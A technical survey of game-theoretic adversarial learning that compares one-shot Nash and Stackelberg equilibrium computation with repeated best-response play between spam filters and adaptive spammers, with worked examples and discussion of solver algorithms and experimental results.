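# Repeated Stackelberg play and one-shot equilibrium computation in adversarial learning

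## The game between a classifier and an attacker

Adversarial learning is the part of machine learning that deals with data someone has altered to make a model fail. The standard example is the spam filter. An email provider labels old messages as spam or legitimate and uses them to fit a classifier, a program that sorts new messages into the two classes. When spammers find that their messages no longer arrive, they rewrite them, for instance by adding innocent words or breaking up telltale ones with punctuation. The provider retrains the filter on the rewritten messages, and the spammers rewrite them again. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, describe the same loop in applications from spam filtering to intrusion detection. *GCC-Spam* (2025), which presents a newer kind of spam detector, still lists spammers' changing tactics among the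 reasons filters become less effective.

The learner and the attacker play a game in the game-theoretic sense, because each side's result depends on what both sides do. The learner chooses the classifier, and the attacker alters the data. Some papers call the learner the data miner or defender. The attacker is also called the adversary or data generator.

Before deploying a filter, the learner can work out how a sensible attacker would respond to each possible one, and choose with those responses in mind. Alternatively, the two sides can play repeatedly, each making its best response to the other's last move. The two procedures can lead to different outcomes, and they require very different kinds of knowledge.

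### The spam game of 2004

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) started the game-theoretic treatment of this loop. Existing methods for data that drift over time did not fit, because ordinary drift does not depend on the model in use, while spammers adapt to the filter.

Their learner uses naive Bayes, a classifier that gives every word a score, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores in a message and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. The attacker wants to push the total below the threshold while losing as little utility as possible. In the simplest version, the attacker can only add words. Each added word lowers the attacker's utility by 1 and each spam message that gets through raises it by 20, so adding more than twenty words is never worthwhile. The best plan is to add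 the lowest-scoring words first.

The learner's answer is to reason backwards from the message that arrives. For a message $x'$, the learner collects every original spam message $x$ that the attacker would have turned into exactly $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}),$$

where $A(x)$ is the attacker's best disguise for $x$. The rest of the classifier stays as it was.

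On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when nobody tampered with them. Once the attacker added words, it missed all 481. The filter that anticipated the attack missed 93 and threw out no legitimate mail. Where the attacker could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating one 164. (These figures come from the runs in which the learner lost 10 for each legitimate message thrown out, against 1 for each spam message let in.)

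These large gains are partly due to the set-up. The attacker planned against the ordinary filter and assumed that the learner knew nothing of the attack. The learner then planned against exactly this attacker and moved last, so its score of 93 was against an attacker who did not respond.

Dalvi and colleagues also played the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the attacker fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and padded the spam with the words most typical of legitimate mail under that model, and the learner then adapted again. The anticipating filter still beat the ordinary one in every round, but play never converged. The padding words were common in one round's spam, so they were no longer typical of legitimate mail under the next model, and the attacker dropped them. Once dropped, they became typical of legitimate mail again, and the attacker went back to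 using them. The learner's average utility kept alternating between two values. The paper left open, among other questions, the conditions under which repeated play reaches an equilibrium.

### Equilibria, leaders and resting points

Write $w$ for the learner's model, $a$ for the attacker's way of altering the data, and $L(w,a)$ and $A(w,a)$ for the costs that the learner and the attacker end up with. (Some papers count payoffs, which a player wants high; a payoff is a cost with the sign reversed.) A best response is the move that is best for a player when the opponent's move is held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves $(w^*,a^*)$, each a best response to the other:

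$$L(w^*,a^*)=\min_w L(w,a^*), \qquad A(w^*,a^*)=\min_a A(w^*,a).$$

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) uses this definition when both players move at the same time, neither knowing the other's choice.

Often one player moves first and the other sees the move before answering. The first is the leader and the second the follower. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will best-respond to it, together with that response. With the learner as leader, and $R(w)$ for the set of the attacker's best responses to $w$, Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, write the learner's problem as

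$$w^* \in \arg\min_w \; \max_{a \in R(w)} L(w,a).$$

If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the inner maximum makes the learner prepare for the most damaging one. The learner's problem is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem that has another player's optimisation problem as a constraint. Bilevel programs are hard to solve in general, and researchers are still developing faster methods for this one. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) presents a recent example.

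One-shot computation solves for an equilibrium of either kind before play, using knowledge of both players' payoffs. The alternative is alternating best responses. The attacker answers $w_t$ with some $a_t \in R(w_t)$, the learner answers $a_t$ with the model $w_{t+1}$ that minimises $L(w,a_t)$, and so on. Economists call this play myopic because the players look only at the next payoff, as Furusawa explains in a programming note on the method.

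Such play stops changing when it reaches a stable point, a model that is already optimal on the data attackers produce in response to it. There, $w$ and $a$ are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. Nothing in the procedure moves play towards the Stackelberg equilibrium, because the learner retrains on past attacks and treats $a$ as fixed, whereas a Stackelberg leader chooses $w$ knowing that $a$ will change in response.

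### When the attacker pays a cost that the learner does not collect

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss, so $A = -L$ and a single function describes everything. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a saddle point, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by deviating alone:

$$L(w^*,a) \le L(w^*,a^*) \le L(w,a^*) \quad \text{for all } w \text{ and } a.$$

If a saddle point exists, the learner gets the same result whether it moves first or second, and much of the difference between Nash and Stackelberg solutions disappears.

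Games against real attackers are rarely zero-sum. In the 2004 spam game, a spam message that gets through untouched is worth 20 to the attacker and −1 to the learner. One that gets through with fifteen added words is worth 5 to the attacker and still −1 to the learner. The added words lower the attacker's payoff by 15 without changing the learner's, whereas in a zero-sum game the learner would gain those 15.

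Brückner and Scheffer's second reason is that the players' aims are not directly opposed. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam without losing real mail. The attacker in their model also incurs a penalty for every change, proportional to the squared distance between the original and altered messages. Dritsoula et al. (2017) likewise give the attacker in their classification game an objective that is not the opposite of the defender's. A learner that assumes such an attacker's objective is the exact opposite of its own prepares for attacks whose penalty would exceed the attacker's gain, and may do worse than necessary against the attacks that actually occur.

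### A game with two moves a side

Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla published a very small version of the spam game in 2009. The attacker either attacks or refrains, and the learner either retrains the filter or leaves it alone. In each cell the attacker's payoff comes first:

| | Learner leaves the filter alone | Learner retrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Attacker refrains** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |

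Suppose first that the attacker leads. In backward induction, we find the follower's best reply to each possible first move, then the leader's best move given those replies. If the attacker attacks, the learner retrains, because retraining gives it 2 rather than 1, and the attacker gets 2. If the attacker refrains, the learner leaves the filter alone, because that gives it 4 rather than 3, and the attacker gets 3. So the attacker refrains, and the outcome is (3, 4).

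Suppose the players alternate best responses, starting from the same cell, where the attacker refrains and the learner leaves the filter unchanged. The attacker switches to attacking, which raises its payoff from 3 to 4. The learner then retrains, which raises its payoff from 1 to 2. Attacking a retrained filter gives the attacker 2 and refraining gives it 1, so it keeps attacking and play stops at (2, 2). Play also stops there from any other starting cell, because attacking is the attacker's better reply to either of the learner's moves, and retraining is the learner's better reply to an attack. For the same reason, (2, 2) is the only Nash equilibrium.

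Both players prefer (3, 4) to (2, 2), and the better outcome comes from the attacker's commitment rather than from calculation before play. A player who computed the Nash equilibrium in advance would also arrive at (2, 2). Commitment by the learner does not improve the outcome either. If the learner leads, the attacker attacks whether or not the learner retrains. The learner gets 2 from retraining and 1 from leaving the filter alone, so it retrains, and the solution is again (2, 2).

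An attacker's commitment to restraint is implausible, because once the learner has left the filter alone, the attacker would prefer to break the promise and collect a payoff of 4. Brückner and Scheffer object on similar grounds to models in which the attacker leads. They argue that the attacker would have to disclose the coming change in the data before the learner chose a model, leaving the learner with only a simple optimisation problem. For spam, the learner is the more natural leader because the filter is in place before the next message arrives.

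If the game lasts several rounds, foresight could partly replace commitment. An attacker that attacks in all three rounds of a three-round game earns 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, because the learner retrains after the first attack and stays on guard, while one that holds back throughout earns 9. An attacker that considers only its next payoff does not compare these totals.

### What each player has to know

One-shot equilibrium computation requires strong assumptions. Brückner and colleagues list four conditions under which it is rational to play a Nash equilibrium: the players move simultaneously, both know both cost functions and all the available moves, both act rationally with respect to their own costs, and there is exactly one equilibrium. The players don't need to know in advance what the opponent will do, because they can derive it from the cost functions.

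The equilibrium should be unique because the players need matching expectations. Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed that two players reach a Nash equilibrium in their expectations if each knows the payoff functions, that the other is rational, and what the other expects them to do. Knowing only the payoffs and that the other is rational doesn't explain how their expectations come to match. A single equilibrium gives both players an obvious move to expect. If there are two equilibria, the players may aim at different ones, and the resulting pair of moves can be arbitrarily bad for both.

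In a Stackelberg game, the leader needs to know the follower's payoff function to predict the reply to every possible commitment, and must assume the follower will act on it. The follower needs only to see the leader's move and know its own payoff. In a small finite game like Liu and Chawla's, a leader with full information can compute the best commitment efficiently. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) notes that a leader who has to learn the best commitment from observed responses needs further assumptions.

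Dalvi and colleagues assume full information but concede that this is unlikely to hold, though they think each side can usually make a rough guess at the other's parameters. Brückner and colleagues call it pessimistic to assume that the attacker sees the whole filter, because email providers do not publish their defences. The opposite assumption, that the attacker knows nothing about the filter, is false if the attacker can send test messages and see which ones arrive.

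Last-move play requires much less information, only the opponent's last move and one's own payoff function. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule of adjustment uncoupled if it doesn't use the other players' payoffs, and remark that what others do is much easier to observe than why they do it. They proved that no uncoupled rule for smooth adjustment in continuous time leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have exactly one. Such rules do exist for some special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's.

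The learner's observations can also be incomplete. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), the learner announces a classifier in each round, and a person who wants a favourable decision, such as a loan applicant, adjusts their features in response. The learner then sees the true label and the adjusted features, but never the original ones. It can retrain on this data but cannot work out how the same person would have responded to a different classifier, which a leader wants to know.

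A player who knows their payoff may still find the best response hard to compute. In the 2004 spam game, finding the attacker's best disguise is in general an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows an efficient exact method, so Dalvi and colleagues rounded the word scores to make it manageable. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) reports that the best response is typically discontinuous in all but the simplest cases, and that research has mostly kept to linear classifiers, where a formula for it exists.

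### Play in the world and play inside an algorithm

Alternating best responses can describe real events or the steps of a computation. A provider that retrains its filter every month on the spam that got through is playing a real game against whoever is sending spam. In each round, it misses some spam and has to label new messages. Brückner and colleagues suggest modelling this case as a repeated simultaneous game, because the learner can add every attack it has seen to its training data.

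A developer can also simulate the whole exchange before deployment by writing down a payoff function for an imagined attacker, having a program compute both sides' moves in turn, and releasing only the final model. The repeated experiment of Dalvi and colleagues worked this way, as does an algorithm that Liu and Chawla published in 2010. *EvoMail* (2025) describes a spam and phishing filter that trains against a simulated "red team", which alters emails to evade it. The red team's reward increases when an email evades the filter or differs from those already in memory, and decreases the further the email has moved from its original.

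In live play, the losses of every round count, and a provider might accept a filter that cycles between two decent states. In a simulation, the intermediate rounds use only computing time, but a cycle leaves the developer with no obvious model to release.

The bigger difference is that in a simulation the developer has to supply the attacker's moves, which requires the attacker's payoff function, just as one-shot computation does. Last-move play requires little information because the real attacker supplies those moves. The red team's reward in *EvoMail* is a guess at the payoff function, with adjustable weights on novelty, evasion and the size of the change. If real spammers weigh these things differently, the rounds may settle and still produce a filter fitted to the simulated attacker rather than to real spammers.

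## Computing an equilibrium in one shot

A developer who can write down both players' payoffs can solve the game before releasing a filter. The right solution depends on what the attacker wants and what it can see. The developer needs a minimax solution against an attacker who only wants to do damage, a Nash equilibrium if the two sides choose without seeing each other's moves, and a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the developer as leader, if the attacker sees the filter first. These solutions differ greatly in how hard they are to compute and how much the developer has to know about the attacker.

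### Preparing for the worst case

A minimax learner chooses the model whose worst possible loss is smallest:

$$\min_w \max_a L(w,a).$$

The attacker's payoff does not appear here, so the learner only has to know which changes the attacker can make. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) studied an attacker who deletes features, such as words in an email.

A linear classifier gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$ and flags a message when the score $w\cdot x$ is positive. Let $y=+1$ for spam and $y=-1$ for legitimate mail, and suppose the attacker can delete up to $K$ features from each message. Deleting feature $j$ removes $w_jx_j$ from the score, so the attacker does the most damage by deleting the $K$ features that most support the correct decision, which are those with the largest positive $y\,w_jx_j$. For example, suppose a spam message contains three telltale words. Filters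 with weights (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give it a score of 3, but after the attacker deletes the most damaging word, the scores are 0 and 2. A learner that prepares for deletions therefore spreads its weight over many words.

This problem is also easy to solve. For any fixed set of deletions, the usual training losses are convex in $w$, which means roughly that they are bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck. The worst-case loss is a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex too, and standard methods find its global minimum.

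The weakness is the same as with zero-sum games. Here, the most damaging deletion might remove the name of the product the spammer is trying to sell.

### Both players move at once

To do better, the learner has to model what the attacker wants. Brückner and colleagues give each player a cost with two parts. With $n$ training messages of equal importance, the costs are

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i}\ell_L(w\cdot x_i',y_i)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2,\qquad A=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\ell_A(w\cdot x_i',y_i)+\frac{\rho_A}{2}\|x_i'-x_i\|^2\Big],$$

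where $x_i$ is an original message and $x_i'$ its altered version. The learner's loss $\ell_L$ is large when the filter gets a message wrong. The attacker's loss $\ell_A$ is large when a message scores high, because the filter then blocks it. The number $\rho_L$ sets the penalty on large weights, a standard guard against fitting the training data too closely (regularisation), and $\rho_A$ sets the price of changing a message. The "attacker" in this model is really everyone who sends mail, including legitimate senders, who also lose out when the filter blocks them.

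An equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. Both losses have to be convex and smooth, both penalties strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount), and both players have to choose from bounded, closed, convex sets. Uniqueness takes more. Write $u=(w,a)$ for a pair of moves, and let $g(u)$ be the vector that stacks the gradient of $L$ in $w$ on top of the gradient of $A$ in $a$. At an equilibrium $u$ neither player can lower its own cost by a small move, so $g(u)\cdot(v-u)\ge 0$ for every other allowed pair $v$. If $v$ were an equilibrium as well, then $g(v)\cdot(u-v)\ge 0$, and adding the two inequalities gives

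$$\big(g(u)-g(v)\big)\cdot(u-v)\le 0.$$

So a game cannot have two equilibria if this product is strictly positive for every two different pairs. It is enough to show that the matrix $M$ of derivatives of $g$ is positive definite, meaning that $v\cdot Mv>0$ for every nonzero vector $v$.

Brückner and Scheffer had already published a uniqueness theorem in 2009, and Kanzow found a mistake in its proof. They had split the derivative matrix into two matrices whose eigenvalues all have positive real parts, and concluded that the sum has the same property. It need not. The matrices

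$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2.

The corrected theorem of 2012 requires the two losses to have the same curvature at every score. Brückner and colleagues call this restriction crucial, since without it the game may have several equilibria. The logistic losses $\ell_L=\log(1+e^{-ys})$ and $\ell_A=\log(1+e^{s})$, with $s$ for the score, satisfy it. The theorem also requires enough regularisation. For logistic losses and equally weighted messages, $\rho_L\rho_A\ge 1$ is sufficient. If the penalty for changing a message is small, say $\rho_A=0.1$, the learner needs $\rho_L\ge 10$ for this guarantee to apply. (A remaining technical condition holds whenever the penalty for changing one message does not depend on the others.) The requirement makes sense statistically,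 because when senders can easily change their messages, old messages are a poor guide to new ones and the learner should not fit them closely. But the guarantee is weakest against the attackers who can change the most, since a heavily regularised filter may be too crude to be useful.

Brückner and colleagues give two ways of computing the equilibrium. The first starts from any pair of moves and measures how much each player could reduce its loss by switching to its best response while the other stays put. The sum of these reductions is zero exactly when the moves form an equilibrium. The method moves both players part of the way towards their best responses, choosing a step that lowers the sum, and repeats. Each iteration requires solving two optimisation problems, which takes a lot of computation. The second method, extragradient descent, takes a trial step, computes the gradients there,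 and uses them for the real step. It avoids a full optimisation in each round and converges to the equilibrium under the uniqueness conditions.

Brückner and Scheffer think a learner should play a Nash equilibrium it has computed under three conditions, which largely match the four listed earlier: the attacker rationally plays its own part of the equilibrium, the equilibrium is unique, and the attacker has no information about the filter before producing its data. Spammers who test their messages against the filter violate the last condition, which is why Brückner and Scheffer made the learner the leader.

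### The learner commits first

When the learner leads, it faces the bilevel program introduced earlier, in which the attacker's problem is nested inside the learner's. Checking a single candidate $w$ requires solving the attacker's problem, and bilevel programs are NP-hard even when every cost and constraint is linear. Limits on what the attacker may write can also make its best response change abruptly as $w$ changes, leaving the learner without a usable gradient.

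Brückner and Scheffer get around part of this by letting the altered messages be any points in feature space. If $\ell_A$ is convex and smooth, the attacker's cost for a given $w$ has exactly one minimum, and it lies where the gradient is zero:

$$\ell_A'(w\cdot x_i')\,w+\rho_A(x_i'-x_i)=0.$$

Rearranging gives

$$x_i'=x_i+\tau_i w,\qquad \tau_i=-\frac{1}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\big(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2\big).$$

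So the attacker always moves a message along the direction $w$, and a single number $\tau_i$ describes everything it does to message $i$. With one such equation per message in place of the inner problem, the learner solves an ordinary constrained problem in $w$ and $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$:

$$\min_{w,\tau}\ \frac1n\sum_i \ell_L\big(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

This step makes the problem somewhat less realistic, because it lets the attacker add a fraction of a word, such as 0.4, whereas a real email either contains a word or does not.

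The attacker's loss determines how the filter changes. If $\ell_A$ is the score itself, then $\ell_A'=1$ and every message's score drops by the same amount, $\|w\|^2/\rho_A$. The learner compensates by requiring spam to clear the threshold by a larger margin than legitimate mail. If the learner uses the hinge loss, the usual loss of a support vector machine (SVM), this gives a known method, the SVM with uneven margins. If $\ell_A$ is instead the logistic loss, $\ell_A'$ is close to zero for messages that already score low, so legitimate senders have little reason to change theirs. In Brückner and Scheffer's calculations with the smallest penalty on changes they tried, senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one, although the model penalized changes to both equally.

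The reformulated problem is not jointly convex in $w$ and $\tau$ because it contains the products $\tau_i\|w\|^2$. Brückner and Scheffer use sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly replaces the problem with a simpler approximation around the current point. Because this method uses only local information, they can guarantee only that it reaches a point satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero-gradient condition to constrained problems. The global optimum satisfies these conditions, but so do other local optima and some points that are not optima.

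### A test on real email

Brückner and Scheffer then compared the solutions on four collections of email: 169,612 messages from an email provider, 128,117 from public mailing lists with spam added, 108,178 from their own and other private mail, and 75,496 from the 2007 TREC benchmark. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest in each collection, trained every method on them, and repeated this 20 times. They tested the methods on the remaining mail, split chronologically into 20 periods. They scored each method by its F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that is flagged.

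For each of the resulting 80 periods they ran a paired t-test between every two methods and counted a win when the difference was significant at the 5% level. Wins and losses of the game-based filters came out as follows:

| | against ordinary SVM | against logistic regression | against worst-case filter | against Nash filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stackelberg filter (logistic attacker)** | 69–6 | 57–5 | 48–9 | 16–14 |
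| **Nash filter** | 72–0 | 72–0 | – | – |
| **Worst-case filter** | 50–8 | 29–0 | – | 2–57 |

Anticipating the attacker clearly helped, and so did modelling the attacker's goals rather than assuming the worst. The worst-case filter, which assumes the attacker aims to raise the learner's loss, beat the ordinary methods but performed much worse than both filters that assume a more realistic attacker.

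The results show little difference between the Stackelberg and Nash filters. The test found no significant difference in 50 of the 80 periods, and the Stackelberg filter won 16 of the other 30 and lost 14. Unlike the Stackelberg filter, the Nash filter never lost to either of the two ordinary methods. Brückner and Scheffer correctly report that their logistic Stackelberg filter won more often than it lost against every rival, but its narrow lead over the Nash filter is weak support for preferring commitment to simultaneous play. The counts are also not fully independent, because the same 20 trained models produced the results for all 20 periods of a collection.

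On the TREC collection, most methods performed about equally well. Its messages span only about three months, and Brückner and Scheffer think the training and test mail came from nearly the same distribution, which would leave little change for a game-based method to anticipate. On the provider's mail, they varied the training set from 50 to 3,200 messages. The game-based filters, except the worst-case one, had the largest advantage when the set was small, but they took considerably more computation.

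A more serious limit of the test is that none of the spammers had seen the filters being compared. All of the mail was old, and the spammers were responding to whatever filters providers used at the time. The experiment therefore shows that training against an imagined attacker makes a filter hold up better as real spam changes. It can't show how well a committed filter does against an attacker who studies that particular filter, which is the situation the Stackelberg model describes.

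### Squared loss, where the best commitment is computable

For one family of games the learner can find the global optimum. Here the model predicts a number rather than a class. The true value is $y$, and the person supplying the data would like the prediction to be $z$. A wine producer might adjust the reported chemistry of a wine to get a higher quality score, for instance. Given $w$, the attacker chooses $x'$ to minimise

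$$(w\cdot x'-z)^2+\kappa\|x'-x\|^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the price of changing the data. Setting the gradient to zero gives $x'=x+\frac{1}{\kappa}(z-w\cdot x')\,w$. Taking the product with $w$ on both sides, and writing $\alpha=\|w\|^2/\kappa$, we get $w\cdot x'=w\cdot x+\alpha(z-w\cdot x')$, and therefore

$$w\cdot x'=\frac{\alpha z+w\cdot x}{1+\alpha}.$$

The prediction is a weighted average of what the learner would have predicted on unaltered data and what the attacker wants it to predict. Larger weights in $w$ move this average closer to the attacker's target, because each unit of change in the data then moves the prediction further.

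The smallest example has one data point with $x=1$ and $y=1$, an attacker who wants the prediction $z=0$, and $\kappa=2$. Then $\alpha=w^2/2$, and the prediction is $2w/(2+w^2)$. A learner that ignores the attacker picks $w=1$, which fits the original data perfectly. The attacker then moves $x$ to 2/3, so the prediction is 2/3 and the squared loss is 1/9, or about 0.111. The best commitment is $w=\sqrt2$, which gives the highest prediction, $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, and a loss of about 0.086, so no choice of $w$ brings the loss to zero. The attacker responds to this commitment by moving $x$ to 0.5. A learner that treated 0.5 as fixed would switch to $w=2$, and its loss after the attacker's next response would again be about 0.111.

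A local solver can fail even on this example. Suppose the search starts at $w=-3$, where the loss is about 2.39. To the left of $-\sqrt2$ the loss falls as $w$ becomes more negative, so a method that only goes downhill moves towards minus infinity, and the loss approaches 1 instead of 0.086.

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020), in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, were the first to solve this game globally. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, explain their method and then improve on it. Start with a guess $q$ for the lowest achievable loss. Some model does at least that well if there are $w$ and $\alpha$ with $\|w\|^2=\kappa\alpha$ and

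$$\|\alpha z+Xw-(1+\alpha)y\|^2\le q(1+\alpha)^2,$$

where $X$ holds the data points as rows and $y$ and $z$ now collect the true and desired values. Everything here is quadratic in $w$ and $\alpha$. A result called the S-lemma turns such a question about two quadratics into a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which some matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Bishop and colleagues solve one of these for each guess and keep halving the range in which the true $q$ can lie, which takes about 30 semidefinite programs.

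Wang and colleagues treated the guess itself as one of the unknowns, so that a single semidefinite program finds the largest value that no model can beat. By changing coordinates to make most of the matrix diagonal, they reduced this further to a second-order cone program, a simpler kind of convex problem with one small constraint per feature. On artificial data with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the repeated search took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. Their headline speed-up of more than 20,000 times compares the cone program with the repeated search, but leaves out the 0.41 seconds needed to change coordinates. Including that time, the speed-up is a little under 10,000 times.

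The methods that find the global solution also had the lowest average prediction error on data about 1,599 red wines, with simulated producers who wanted low scores raised. Ordinary ridge regression and Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 local approach both had higher average errors.

Changing coordinates becomes the bottleneck when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed it with a substitution:

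$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\kappa\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

Since $\|w\|^2=\kappa\alpha$, these always satisfy $\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$, so they lie on a sphere of radius 1. The prediction, which was a fraction, is now linear:

$$\frac{\alpha z+w\cdot x}{1+\alpha}=\frac{1+\tilde\alpha}{2}\,z+\frac{\sqrt\kappa}{2}\,\tilde w\cdot x.$$

The bilevel program reduces to a least squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere.

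The one-point example shows why this helps. The loss is now $(\tilde w/\sqrt2-1)^2$ on a circle, with its minimum at $\tilde w=1$, $\tilde\alpha=0$, which translates back to $w=\sqrt2$. The search that started at $w=-3$ and diverged now starts at $\tilde w\approx-0.77$ and goes downhill along the circle. It passes through $\tilde w=0$, $\tilde\alpha=1$, which corresponds to infinitely large $w$, and continues to the optimum on the other side.

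A sphere is not a convex set, but numerical analysts have studied this problem for decades and know how to recognise its global solution. With the loss written as $r\cdot Hr+2g\cdot r$ plus a constant, where $r$ stacks $\tilde w$ and $\tilde\alpha$, a point on the sphere is globally optimal if, for some number $\lambda$,

$$(H+\lambda I)\,r=-g\quad\text{and}\quad H+\lambda I \text{ has no negative eigenvalues}.$$

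Wang and colleagues solved the 2022 version with a Lanczos method, which uses the data matrix only to multiply vectors and so runs faster when most entries are zero. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and 1% of entries nonzero, it took 2.4 seconds, while the cone program took 1,539 seconds.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (April 2026) presents the newest solver in this line. It keeps two copies of the unknown, one free and one confined to the sphere. In each round it solves a linear system for the free copy, scales the other back to length 1, and adjusts a correction term that pulls the two together. The linear system has the same matrix every time, so the program factorises it once at the start. With 30,000 features, 15,000 examples and only 0.01% of entries nonzero, the solver took 0.68 seconds, compared with 1.35 for the Lanczos method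 and 342 for the cone program on the same computer. It was slower than the Lanczos method when 1% of entries were nonzero, taking 63 seconds compared with 6.5. It was also slower with 0.01% of entries nonzero when there were three times as many examples as features, taking 9.0 seconds compared with 2.8.

The 2026 paper's claim of global optimality is also stronger than its proof supports. The proof relies on the solver converging to a KKT point and on every KKT point of this problem being globally optimal, but the worst point on the sphere also satisfies the KKT conditions. In the one-point example, that point is $\tilde w=-1$, where the loss is 2.91. It satisfies the equation above with $\lambda\approx-1.21$ but fails the eigenvalue test, which the proof omits. In the experiments, the solver did find the optimum, agreeing with the cone program to within about one part in 10,000 on the real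 data sets, so the gap in the proof may matter little in practice. A user could also run the eigenvalue test on the solver's final point.

Computing time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for this game, but knowing $z$ and $\kappa$ still is. In all of these experiments the researchers chose both themselves, so the solver used the simulated attacker's exact values. With the wrong values, an exact solution can do worse than ignoring the attacker. Suppose that in the one-point example the learner believes $\kappa=2$ and commits to $w=\sqrt2$, but the true value is $\kappa=0.5$. The prediction drops to 0.28 and the loss is 0.51. The naive choice $w=1$, which ignores the attacker, would have lost 0.44, and the best commitment for the true $\kappa$, $w\approx0.71$, loses 0.42.

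### Randomised classifiers

Each equilibrium so far consists of a single model and a single way of altering the data. The existence result for Nash equilibria required convex losses and convex sets of moves, and many natural games have neither. For example, if a spam filter's loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the loss is not convex because it jumps between the two values. If the spammer has only two tricks to choose from, the set of moves is not convex either, because it contains nothing halfway between them.

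Suppose a learner's filter can scan either the text or the images of each message, but not both. A spammer can put an advertisement in the text, which earns 4 if it gets through, or in an image, which earns 2. An advertisement in the scanned part is blocked and earns nothing, and the learner loses 1 whenever one gets through. If the filter always scans the same part, the spammer uses the other, and the learner would then rather scan that one. No pair of definite moves is therefore an equilibrium, and the learner loses 1 on every message if the spammer can see which part a fixed filter scans.

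The learner can do better by choosing at random whether to scan text or images for each message. If it scans text with probability $p$, the spammer expects $4(1-p)$ from text and $2p$ from images, and these are equal at $p=2/3$. If the spammer uses text half the time, the learner is indifferent between scanning text and images. These two mixtures form the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which the learner loses 1/2 on average.

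The learner can do better than that by committing to its probabilities. Suppose the spammer knows these probabilities but not which part the filter will scan in a particular message. If the learner commits to $p=0.66$, just under 2/3, text earns the spammer slightly more than images, so it always uses text. The filter then catches 66% of the advertisements and the learner loses 0.34. The difference between Nash and Stackelberg is clear in this game, unlike in the 2011 email test. This advantage depends on the learner knowing the spammer's earnings fairly precisely, since at $p=0.68$ the spammer switches to images and the learner loses 0.68.

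Dritsoula et al. (2017) compute equilibria of this randomised kind for a defender who has to tell attacks from normal activity, and give an efficient algorithm that finds all the Nash equilibria of their game. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, extend the approach to a defender who is unsure what the attacker wants. The number of possible classifiers grows exponentially with the number of possible messages, so the defender could not list them all, let alone assign each a probability. Roussillon and Loiseau show that at equilibrium the defender needs only threshold-type classifiers with few parameters, which makes the computation manageable.

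## Repeated play in which each side answers the other's last move

In 2010, Liu and Chawla published an algorithm that plays the game between attacker and classifier in rounds instead of solving it once. In each round, the algorithm finds the attacker's best change to the data against the current classifier, then retrains the classifier on the changed data. It stops when the attacker's payoff no longer rises, and Liu and Chawla call the result a Nash equilibrium.

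### The objective and the algorithm

The attacker adds a vector $a$ to the spam messages and leaves legitimate mail alone. In the notation of the one-shot games, the objective is

$$\max_a\,\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_i \ell(w\cdot x_i',y_i)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2-\frac{\rho_A}{2}\|a\|^2,$$

where $x_i'=x_i+a$ for spam and $x_i'=x_i$ for legitimate mail. The attacker wants this quantity high and the learner wants it low.

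With a single function for both players, the game is formally zero-sum, but it has the same best responses, and therefore the same Nash equilibria, as a game where each player's objective includes only its own penalty. The attacker's penalty doesn't contain $w$, so it doesn't affect the learner's best response, and the learner's penalty likewise doesn't affect the attacker's. The best commitment can differ, however, because the single function counts the learner's penalty as the attacker's gain. An attacker that commits first is then rewarded for driving the learner to larger weights, even though a real spammer has no interest in doing so.

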